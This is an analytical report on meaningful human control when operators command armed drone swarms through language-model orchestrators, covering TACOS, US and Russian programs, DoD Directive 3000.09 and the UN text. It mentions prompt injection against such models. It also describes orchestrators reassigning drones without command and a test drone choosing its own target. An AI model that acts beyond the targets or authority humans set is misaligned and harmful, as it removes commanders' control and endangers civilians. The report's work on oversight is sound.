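# Meaningful human control when operators command weapons by conversation

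## How weapons are commanded in plain language

Armed forces have mostly directed drones and other uncrewed vehicles through joysticks, menus and preset routes, often with at least one trained person per vehicle. Developers in the United States and Russia are now showing software that takes spoken or typed orders in ordinary language and passes them to a whole group of vehicles. Conversational tasking means giving a weapon or a group of vehicles its mission this way, with the system able to reply. The operator is the person who gives the orders and supervises what follows. An orchestrator is the software that turns one order from the operator into instructions for each vehicle. Some orchestrators rely on a language model, which is an AI system trained on text to interpret and produce language. The model turns orders into plans and data into reports.

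Plain-language command attracts interest partly because a force cannot supply a thousand pilots for a thousand drones. In Military Times' *Voice-controlled drones a military game changer, Primordial Labs says* (2025), Lee Ritholtz, who heads the American company Primordial Labs, argues that screens also fail at that scale because no designer can build enough menus and buttons to express every constraint a commander might want. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, gives a related reason in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). He asks for software that takes orders the way people already give them, in plain language that states the desired effects, constraints, timing and priorities.

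Feeling in command of a weapon is poor evidence of controlling it. Talking to a weapon in plain language can feel like giving orders to a competent subordinate, and perhaps it works as well, but several programs stand between the spoken words and the movement of a vehicle, and the operator may see little of what each one does. Whether the operator has control matters to anyone who has to judge if such a system meets the demand for meaningful human control, which is that people, not machines, determine the use of force in a way that is informed, timely and answerable.

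Soldiers had reason to distrust ordinary language long before machines could take orders in it. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026), a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, cites the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg, where subordinates misread vague orders with disastrous results. Armies responded with phonetic alphabets, fixed formats for orders, and readback, in which the receiver restates an order so that the sender can check it. For orders to machines, specialists tried to design an unambiguous "battle management language", but Freestone reports that nobody has yet produced one that works both between people and between people and machines. Conversational tasking instead keeps ordinary language and relies on software to handle the ambiguity.

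### An invented mission

In a hypothetical mission, one operator uses eight armed drones to search a valley 12 km long and 5 km wide, with a village at one end. The valley covers 60 square kilometres, or 7.5 for each drone if they share it evenly. According to intelligence reports, it contains four rocket launchers. The radio link between the operator and the drones sometimes drops out.

An operator says over the radio, "Search the valley, find the launchers and destroy them. Keep clear of the village." This is a goal-level order, in which the operator specifies a result and leaves the system to find the targets or the means.

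### From spoken order to vehicle action

The system first converts speech to text. Mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty", or one place name as another, can have large effects, and battlefields are loud. Mick Adkins of Primordial Labs told FlightGlobal that the company had built background noise into its speech model and tested it in cluttered surroundings. An operator could catch a wrong word if the transcript appeared on a screen, but will not be reading it while watching the surroundings. Yet the case for voice control, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'*, is that troops in combat want to keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings.

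Next, software has to work out what the operator is asking for. A language model can do this, but it is not the only means. Ritholtz said in March 2025 that Anura, his company's voice control software, used no large language model and ran entirely on local hardware. *TACOS* (Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera, 2025) describes a civilian system from the Politecnico di Milano that uses two language models to direct a group of drones. The first, the Coordinator, receives the user's words together with the position and status of every drone, a list of known objects and obstacles, any unfinished tasks, and the full conversation so far. Having the full conversation lets the model understand an order such as "go back to the last location". It also means that something the operator said twenty minutes ago can affect how the model interprets the next order.

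In the valley, the model would have to decide where the search area ends, what counts as a launcher, and how many metres "clear" means, because the operator specified none of these. Freestone points out that military orders always rely on unspoken intent, such as that a unit should avoid taking casualties, and that neither a person nor a machine can extract it from the words alone. People fill in what is missing using shared training, while a language model uses its own training and whatever context it receives. The operator sees the model's interpretation only if the system displays it.

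Freestone also warns that an adversary may be able to steer a language model by planting words where the model will read them. A conventional program keeps instructions separate from data, but a language model takes in both as text. Freestone therefore advises against using language models for tasks that require high trust or autonomous decisions. This argument is based on linguistics and known attacks against such models, not on trials with vehicles, so it gives a reason to expect misreadings but does not show how often they would occur.

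The Coordinator then writes a plan and an explanation of its reasoning. TACOS allows five actions: arm and take off, fly to a set of coordinates, start tracking an object, stop tracking it, and land. The model has to build every plan from these actions, so whoever writes the list decides in advance what an order can lead to. For the valley, the most important choice about control may come well before the mission, when someone decides whether the software may issue a "strike" action by itself or only after the operator approves.

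This written plan is the easiest part of the chain for a person to inspect, because it makes a vague order specific. The system's design determines whether anyone gets to inspect it. In TACOS, the first model passes the plan to the second, and the user intervenes by sending a new instruction, which forces a new plan. A different design would hold the plan until the operator approved it.

The other language model, the Supervisor, also uses the explanation to put the actions in order and match them to drones. Nazzari and colleagues removed the explanation in simulations with 6, 12 and 20 drones, with 50 runs for each arrangement. Success fell at every group size, and with six drones the job took nearly two extra rounds of instructions on average. When they had a single model do both jobs, it often sent different drones to repeat the same action. Repetition wastes time when the drones carry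 cameras, but with armed drones it could put a second weapon on a place that the first had already hit.

The operator's knowledge starts to lag when the software assigns tasks to the drones. In one simulation, six drones had to inspect 15 parked cars. The Coordinator used five of them in three rounds and left the sixth idle. The target then fled, the user asked for it to be followed, and two drones failed, including the one following the target. The software replanned and assigned another drone to the target without a new command. A busy user would want this in a search. Over the valley, the same behaviour might move a drone from the empty end to the village end because a neighbouring drone had crashed, and the operator would learn of it afterwards, if at all. The number of drones the model assigns also varies from run to run, because language models generate text partly at random, so two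 operators who give the same order may get different deployments.

Ordinary control software flies the aircraft, making adjustments many times a second, which is too fast for any language model. Ritholtz describes Anura similarly, as "a wrap around other people's autonomy". On a computer with a workstation graphics card, the Coordinator took 9.3 seconds on average to respond and the Supervisor just under 6. An order therefore took about 15 seconds to produce a first action, in which time a lorry at 60 km/h covers some 250 metres. Faster hardware would shorten the delay. The TACOS tests do not show how well such a system recognises objects, because Nazzari and colleagues gave it the exact position of every object in its simulated world. Separate recognition software would have to tell a launcher from a lorry, and the language model would rely on the result.

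Finally, data come back as sentences. Jennifer Rochlis of Teledyne FLIR, which makes the Black Hornet pocket helicopter, told FlightGlobal that a drone might one day talk to its user, and compared this to a cockpit alarm that says "pull up" instead of beeping. A spoken report takes less attention because it leaves things out. "Two launchers found, continuing search" omits the recognition software's confidence and what stood beside the vehicles. An operator with a screen can check the video, and the Black Hornet's tablet kept live video and touch control when its makers added voice control. But checking and correcting both need a working link, so while the radio is silent over the valley, the operator can neither see what the drones are doing nor change it.

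### What has been announced, tested and fielded

Public statements about these systems tend to be unclear about how far along the systems are. In this report, a system is "announced" once its maker or buyer has described it, "tested" once it has run on real or simulated vehicles, and "fielded" once units carry it on operations.

The US Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge has reached testing. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Navy, offering up to $100 million in awards. Companies go through a series of short trials called sprints, and any company that fails one drops out. Breaking Defense quotes sample orders from the guidance to industry. In one, the operator tells craft 1 to 5 to form up "in echelon left", a staggered diagonal line. In another, the operator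 tells them to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a named line, so the software must judge what counts as a threat. The guidance also warns against displays that give operators a false impression of control when communications fail.

The challenge was originally scheduled to run in successive stages over about six months, but it was still running ten months after its launch. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which relays a government announcement of 19 November, reports that the results will become public when the challenge ends. In it, Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL and senior chief petty officer who works on the Navy's uncrewed systems, talks about reducing operator workload. Until the results are published, outsiders have no error rates or operator studies to check whether the software does this.

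Several of the best-known AI companies sought to take part in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) named SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI as competitors, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had submitted a proposal. Google passed the first selection but withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

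OpenAI joined the US drone swarm trial through two defence companies. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. Several defence officials wanted all generative AI confined to translation, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. This restriction keeps a language model from firing weapons, but the model may still shape the mission through its translation. In TACOS, translating a request into instructions determined what the drones would inspect and how many would go. A model that composes the plan has much more room to shape a mission than one that fills in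 a fixed form.

Swarm Forge, a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026, came closer to the use of force. A lead drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds of one another. The narrator of the official video said that the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. These statements could both be true if the operator marked the tanks and the lead drone then located them, but they give different impressions of who chose the targets. Neither statement mentions a spoken order, so the experiment is evidence that one person can send several drones to attack, but little evidence that a person can do so by conversation.

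Anura has the longest public record. At a demonstration in Virginia in early 2025, a former Marine told a small quadcopter by radio to climb 125 feet and move 50 metres north of a soccer goal, and it did. Roaten, in *US Army to test UAS, UGV voice control through experimental units*, reported plans to try the software with three types of small drone in the 10th Mountain and 3rd Infantry Divisions. The company put the 2025 supply for Army experiments, testing and training at 8,000 licences or more, a figure that doesn't show how many soldiers use the software. Roaten also wrote that Army special operations troops were already using Anura, which is the closest any system in this group has come to fielding. According to Breaking Defense, the company made the more modest claim of field tests for special operators.

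HigherGov's contract record *W5170126CA118* lists a one-year Army research award to Primordial Labs in April 2026, worth up to $1.9 million, for voice command of mixed human and machine formations. On 7 October 2026, General Dynamics Land Systems (2026) announced an agreement to extend Anura across its combat vehicles, so that crews could state goals and constraints while the software operated the sensors, displays, communications and uncrewed systems. The announcement gives no fielding date and does not include weapons in its list of subsystems. The drones in the 2025 Army plans were also reconnaissance types. Anura's record therefore supports the claim that soldiers can fly small drones by voice, but it includes little public testing of voice control of weapons.

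The Russian system appeared in public on the same October day, at a drone congress in St Petersburg. Mironov (2026), in *В России создали систему управления роем дронов с помощью голоса* ("Russia has created a system for controlling a drone swarm by voice"), described it for the state broadcaster's news site, drawing on the news agency TASS. Its developer, the Ushkuynik research and production centre, says it works with groups of ground or air vehicles. The operator speaks or types a task into an application. The software checks whether the vehicles can carry it out and divides the mission among them. The operator then confirms the start and can follow the vehicles' movements and progress. Mironov gives no test results and mentions neither weapons nor delivery to troops, so the system is classed here as announced.

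### In the loop and on the loop

A person is in the loop when the machine cannot take a given step without their approval, and on the loop when the machine proceeds by itself while they watch and can intervene. Ushkuynik's confirmation step puts the Russian operator in the loop for the start of the mission. By Mironov's description, the operator is on the loop from then on. Makers do not always follow this distinction. The defence company Scout AI advertises an orchestrator, Fury, that autonomously redirects vehicles and sequences their next actions once one of them has identified a target. The company describes a human as "in the loop for supervision", though by the usual definitions that person is on the loop.

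The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" make sense only when applied to a particular step. The operator of the drones over the valley might be in the loop when approving the search plan, on the loop while the drones fly it, and neither whenever the radio link drops. If the system requires approval for each strike, the operator is in the loop again at that point, provided the request can get through.

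Being on the loop is useful only if the operator knows when to step in. This knowledge is usually called situation awareness, and it consists of perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Here it would include seeing that a drone has stopped over a vehicle, understanding that the vehicle is close to the first houses of the village, and anticipating that an attack could begin before the link returns. Most of this information reaches the operator through the system's own reports, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it omits, instead of checking other evidence. An operator who hears "launcher found" and approves a strike without opening the video may be showing this bias. The same may be true of an operator who never thinks about the houses because no report has mentioned them.

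## What human control over weapons is required to mean

An operator who approves a strike without opening the video is still in the loop. Most people would hesitate to call this control, but they need a standard to explain what was missing, and existing standards have different requirements. Campaigners and philosophers have tried to define control itself. The Pentagon's main rule instead requires human "judgment", and diplomats in Geneva have argued over which of the two words should come first.

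### The origins of the phrase

The British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British policy (Horowitz and Scharre, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, 2015). By May 2014 the phrase was a major theme of the first United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Many supporters of a ban on these weapons wanted to require meaningful human control over all weapons, and expected autonomous ones to fail the requirement.

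Horowitz and Scharre asked what "meaningful human control" adds to the law of war, which already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions. They found three concerns behind the phrase. The first is an accountability gap. If a weapon malfunctions and strikes a target that the person who launched it did not choose, perhaps nobody is accountable for the deaths. The second is moral, as some writers hold that people ought to weigh lives themselves, even if a machine could do it lawfully. The third is safety, since an autonomous weapon that goes wrong might attack many wrong targets before anyone stops it.

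People who use the phrase also disagree about its legal status. Some treat human control as a means of complying with existing law. Others treat it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal. Suppose the drones over the valley destroyed the four launchers and harmed no villager, but the operator approved each strike without understanding it. The first group might find nothing unlawful in the result, while the second would say the mission failed to meet the requirement.

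The primer's own definition has three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must make the operators' control effective. The operator who skipped the video made a decision that was hardly informed, so it falls short of the first requirement.

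Horowitz and Scharre did not want a definition so strict that it would condemn weapons already in ordinary use. They count a fighter pilot as having meaningful control when firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, even though the pilot may have only seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and computers, and fires a missile that a computer then guides. Relying on a machine's account of the battlefield therefore does not by itself rule out control, which helps the case for conversational tasking. But the comparison holds only if the operator knows how the machine's account can go wrong. Pilots train on a display whose symbols have fixed meanings, whereas a language model writes each report anew and may describe the same scene differently from one report to the next.

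### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition of meaningful human control that does not require anyone to watch the weapon constantly. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action when it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this theory to people and machines working together, and set two conditions for control.

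The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The operator over the valley wants the launchers destroyed and the villagers unharmed. If a family walks out of the village towards a launcher, the operator's wish to keep the villagers unharmed counts against an attack, and a system that tracks this reason would hold off or ask. A system that fired after checking only its distance from the houses would fail the condition, even though it had followed the words of the order.

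The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to recognise their own moral responsibility for those effects. An engineer who knows that the model confuses place names, but not that a unit is using it near a village, does not meet this condition. Neither does an operator who accepts responsibility but has never learned how the software identifies a launcher.

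By this account, a person can lack control over a weapon they fire themselves and have control over one that operates autonomously. Conversational tasking might improve tracking, because operators can use ordinary language to give reasons that a menu has no option for, such as that families are sheltering at the north end of the village. But a reply that mentions the families does not show that their presence affects what the drones do. To find out, a tester would have to run the same mission with and without the families and compare the drones' behavior.

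The conditions do not specify whose "relevant reasons" should prevail if the operator wants speed, the commander wants restraint and the legal adviser wants a wider margin around the village. Tracing also gets harder as more companies contribute, because each may understand only the part it supplies, such as the speech software, the language model or the recognition software.

### The American directive

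Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum. This rule covers what the weapon makes possible, not how people use it. A separate clause requires those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

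If the requirement is for judgment instead of control, a commander can exercise that judgment hours before launch, by choosing the area, the duration and the kind of target, and then have no contact with the weapon. Whether that would be enough for the valley depends on how much can change there between the choice and the strike.

Other parts of the directive are more exacting. They require testing and training to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon cannot do this, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator. A joystick operator's movements reveal most of the intention, but when the order is spoken, someone first has to establish what the operator intended. For example, a tester cannot judge whether the drones kept "clear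 of the village" as intended until the operator has specified a distance.

The directive also sets three requirements for the interface, so that operators can make informed decisions about engaging targets. The first is that trained operators must be able to understand it readily, for example because it clearly shows which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. Menus partly do this because their buttons show what operators can tell the machine to do, but an empty text box or an open microphone doesn't show these options. A conversational system could meet this requirement by displaying its plan before acting, with the operator's steps marked separately from its own.

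The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. If a drone had just crashed, a message saying only "continuing search" would hardly meet this requirement. Finally, operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. Saying "stop" is a clear procedure only if the speech software recognizes the word over gunfire and the operator knows whether it stops one drone, all eight, or only the current attack.

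All three duties are about what the operator can understand, see and switch on or off. None expressly requires the system to show how it interpreted the operator's words. The duty to show "which actions the system will perform" arguably requires this, and a cautious test officer would read it that way, but a developer could meet a narrower reading with a training manual and a status light.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the reconnaissance drones in the Army's plans for Anura, but it would cover the same software directing armed drones. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive systems are exempt from this approval, so developers have a reason to care how the directive defines target selection. A substantial change to an approved weapon's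 algorithms can require a new review, so replacing the language model with a newer one could mean those officials have to review the system again.

A June 2026 presidential order called for the directive to be updated within 90 days, a deadline that passed by the end of September. Commanders and testers therefore need to check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording. Even if a later version dropped the three interface duties, they would still be a sensible minimum for a conversational system, because an operator who cannot tell what the system is about to do can exercise little judgment.

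### The United Nations text

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its member states gave a group of governmental experts three years, from 2024 to 2026, to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The chair extended the final session past its last scheduled day, 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 countries reached agreement the next day.

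The agreed text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technological components, operating together, that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life and without intervention by a human operating the system. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same thing. Sari doubts this because a loose network of sensors and software can operate together with a weapon without being necessary to it, and the network's parts might then need the legal review required for new weapons.

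The new wording could affect companies that supply only a translation layer, as OpenAI reportedly did in the US drone swarm trial. If the drones cannot receive an order without the language model, the model looks like a component under either wording. If the operator can also give orders by tablet, the company might have argued under the old wording that its model was an optional extra. The new wording weakens that argument.

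The description also depends on what a system can do, rather than what it was designed to do. The chair said this shortly before the adoption, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. An orchestrator that asks for approval before every strike, but has a setting to turn the approvals off, therefore still seems to fit the description. The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it, the weapon still fits the description.

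The GGE on LAWS changed its wording on human control late in its work. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of 18 December, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By the final session the chair was proposing "control and human judgment", and Turkey's delegate used that wording to refer to the text just before its adoption.

The transcript of the final session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the reasons for the change. Israel's delegate objected that "human judgment and control", read as a single concept, suggests continuing human control of the weapon while it operates. The British delegate argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that lawful use may need. This argument has some merit, because a programmed boundary that no drone can cross might protect the village better than a tired person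 watching eight video feeds.

Still, the earlier word order had an advantage, because if "control" need not be human, a developer could count one language model checking another's plan as a control measure. In a statement to the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to attach "human" to both words. Greece's delegate also preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one, reasoning that the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. That interpretation depends largely on reading the paragraph as a whole.

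The experts also debated how long control has to last. One proposal would have required people to remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate replied that in air defence, missiles arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took a middle position, saying that the law does not necessarily demand direct control of the weapon but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. By that test, losing the radio link over the valley is a loss of control only if the operator can no longer anticipate and limit what the drones will do.

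The drafts backed the general requirement with more specific measures, including limits on a weapon's targets and on the area and duration of its operation, the ability to deactivate it, and an assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters. Turkey recorded its understanding that the measures let a weapon act autonomously within parameters a human has already authorised. That reading leaves room for dispute about a conversational system. When an orchestrator moves a drone to the village end of the valley because another has crashed, it may be working within the authorised mission or changing it, and it probably isn't clear from the operator's original order which it is doing.

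The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objects that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. The ICRC contrasts these with a civilian bus that carried troops for a time and then returned to civilian use. Similarly, if a farm lorry in the valley carried rockets yesterday, an order to "destroy the launchers" does not help the system determine whether the lorry is still a military objective.

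Explainability also lost the equal standing it had in the July draft, which listed it beside predictability, reliability and traceability. Chile's delegate complained about this the day before adoption, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The change is unfortunate for conversational systems, whose operators will often want to know why the software interpreted an order as it did. The final text does require that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the following week. Because this requirement is about effects, a developer might meet it without being able to explain any single decision.

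Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the result was well below expectations and blamed late changes by a few delegations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also criticizes the final report but treats it as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Those negotiations did not begin. At the treaty's review conference in November, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, as Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' tally in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* dates from the middle of that week. But the conference decides by consensus. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold writes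 that Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the document should bind states, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No agreement to start negotiations on legally binding rules for autonomous weapons; drafting continues until 2028"). For now, a negotiator can cite the September text as evidence of what states were willing to accept, but not as a new legal duty. Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war.

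### For and against a vague standard

None of these standards specifies how much control is enough, and many governments do not want them to. Weapons differ too much for a single threshold. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles must fire within seconds, while a search of a valley may take hours and leave time for questions. Canada's delegate argued on similar grounds that the measures should depend on context and that states should not have to apply all of them in every case. The law of war also relies on judgment, requiring commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage without setting a ratio.

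General wording also lasts longer. If diplomats had defined control in 2013 by the joysticks and screens of the time, they might have left out systems that take orders in conversation. General wording can also win agreement where precise wording would not. Norway's delegate described the September draft as a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that weakening it further would make it hard to support.

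However, states can agree on a text without agreeing on what human control requires. Russia's delegate called human control important for compliance with the law but insisted in the same speech that each state should choose its forms and methods. Austria's delegate wanted humans always in control and warned against many different national interpretations. Both governments joined the consensus on the same text. Horowitz and Scharre had already warned in 2015 that, without a clear definition, the phrase "meaningful human control" risked becoming a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only appears to settle the matter.

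Bangladesh's delegate warned that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" risk turning safeguards into options, and that human involvement may become "merely remote or procedural". A test officer has the same problem with the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a developer can describe almost any arrangement as appropriate and the officer has no agreed ground for failing it.

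The ICRC's delegate argued that the measures need not be optional because they already leave the numbers open, with no maximum area or duration. This seems right. The acceptable delay before an operator can stop a weapon can reasonably vary between air defence and a search near a village, but it is much less reasonable for a developer to decide whether anyone measures the delay at all.

*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026) ("Human control in the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems"), from the German parliament's research service, lists criteria for human control under the headings of information and understanding, predictability, supervision, effective intervention and the attribution of responsibility. It treats lost radio links and swarms as special cases. The criteria suit a drone with a conventional control panel well. When operators command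 a weapon by conversation, the system may also misinterpret a sensible order, and the list has no separate heading for this problem.

### Five questions about a conversational system

A person judging a weapon commanded by conversation can ask five questions about each mission, based on the standards above. A bad answer to any one of them is not offset by good answers to the other four.

1. Did the operator know enough? The operator needs information about the target and its surroundings, and about the system's own weaknesses. It has to be available before the decision, so a complete log that someone reads the next day does not help.

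2. Did the system take the order as meant? This is the tracking condition applied to language. A tester can ask the operator to write down the intended area, targets and limits before the mission, and then compare them with the plan that the system produced.

3. Was refusal a real option? An approval means little if the operator had three seconds, saw only the system's recommendation, or expected trouble for saying no. Records from trials in which the system proposes some bad strikes would show whether operators turn them down.

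4. Could the operator intervene in time? The delay includes noticing the problem, giving the order, the software's processing and the radio link. Where no human could be fast enough, the limits set before launch have to do the work, and they should be correspondingly narrow.

5. Can someone answer for the result? A named person must have had both the authority over the decision and enough understanding of the system to foresee what might follow. An operator who had neither is a convenient person to blame, and blaming that operator would leave the accountability gap where it was.

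## Setting the task: does naming a goal select the targets?

The answers to those five questions depend heavily on how much the operator settles in the order itself. Suppose a supply convoy also has to drive through the valley, and the operator could give the eight drones any one of these orders:

1. "Strike the vehicle marked on the screen."
2. "Destroy the four launchers by the bridge."
3. "Destroy any launcher in the valley within 30 minutes."
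4. "Stop the rocket fire from the valley."
5. "Protect the convoy."

Each order leaves more to the system than the one above it. The operator's original order, to search the valley and destroy the launchers, is closest to "destroy any launcher in the valley" but has no time limit. We first assume that the drones attack without further approval from the operator.

### Who selects the target

US policy classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, to engage. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override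 it.

The directive defines an operator as a person, so a developer can't call a drone semi-autonomous just because it attacks only what the orchestrator assigns to it. If software chose and assigned the target, no operator selected it.

A semi-autonomous weapon may still, by itself, find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire, and home in. So when the operator says "strike the vehicle marked on the screen", they select the target even if recognition software placed the mark, provided they really decided to attack that vehicle. Software may soon place more of these marks. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* ("USA: the Pentagon revises its military targeting doctrine"), cites documents seen by Bloomberg in reporting that a doctrine approved in April 2026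 opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

The order "Destroy the four launchers by the bridge" appears to name a specific target group, which the directive describes as a discrete set, such as one formation of tanks. If the operator has watched four launchers on video and wants those four destroyed, the operator has selected them, and the drones may decide which to hit first. But an operator who has only an intelligence report has chosen a place and a number. The drones must then identify which vehicles fit, and it is doubtful that the operator has selected any of them.

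Even targets that an operator has seen can move before the weapons reach them. In Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Noah Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Tan considers it uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks, even within the original search area, because this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the order. It would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible for any unlawful strike that followed.

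At 30 km/h a tank covers 10 km in 20 minutes, so each one could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, along with vehicles that never belonged to the formation. The directive addresses a similar problem with missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. It counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that the seeker, once it switches on, will find only the selected targets. By analogy, the operator's choice still holds after a short flight to a small area, or after the tanks scatter if a drone has kept every one in view. But a drone that has to search again and decide whether a tank is one of the originals is identifying a target for engagement, which is what the directive means by selection. The cautious course is to treat the scattered tanks as a new task and refer it back to the operator.

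If an operator tells a system to "destroy any launcher in the valley within 30 minutes", the system selects the targets, so the weapon is autonomous. Under the directive, a general class of targets is not a specific target group, and neither is a specific type, such as one model of tank. The valley and the 30-minute limit only restrict where and when the system can select targets.

A Swedish test in January 2026 followed much the same pattern. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone chose its target but relied on a map that people had drawn. According to InternetUA's retelling of the article, the drone found several objects on a snowy test range, rated an armoured engineering vehicle the most valuable, and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by throughout but did not intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon may rank targets that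 an operator has selected, but nobody had selected the objects this drone ranked.

Outside a test range, investigators can find it hard to establish what the operator chose. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) ("Russia is testing fully AI-controlled attack drones, Ukraine believes"), citing The New York Times, reports that the Ukrainian military examined the wreckage of this and other drones and believes it can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. To determine who selected the petrol station, an investigator would need to know whether the crew had specified that building, petrol stations in general, or only a part of the city.

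"Stop the rocket fire from the valley" doesn't even name a type of target. The system might attack a launcher, a lorry carrying ammunition, a man spotting for the crews by telephone, or the bridge the launchers use. "Protect the convoy" leaves out the enemy, the place and the time as well, so the system has to decide what counts as a threat. If the system acts on either order alone, it is an autonomous weapon.

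If the operator had to choose each target after the drones found it, the answer would change for all three of these wider orders. The drones would only propose targets, and the system would be semi-autonomous in US terms.

### How a few words can change the category

The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons also covers any semi-autonomous weapon that has a mode in which it is intended to act autonomously. On a conventional control panel, that mode is a setting that designers can leave out. But an operator who speaks to the system can go from "the four launchers by the bridge" to "any launcher in the valley" by changing a few words.

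A developer who wants the lighter treatment therefore has to make the software reject the wider order or give the operator a list of vehicles to choose from. A test officer can check this by giving the wider order in many phrasings and counting how often the drones go ahead. The directive also requires combatant commanders to ensure that their forces do not use weapons outside the exempt categories without approval.

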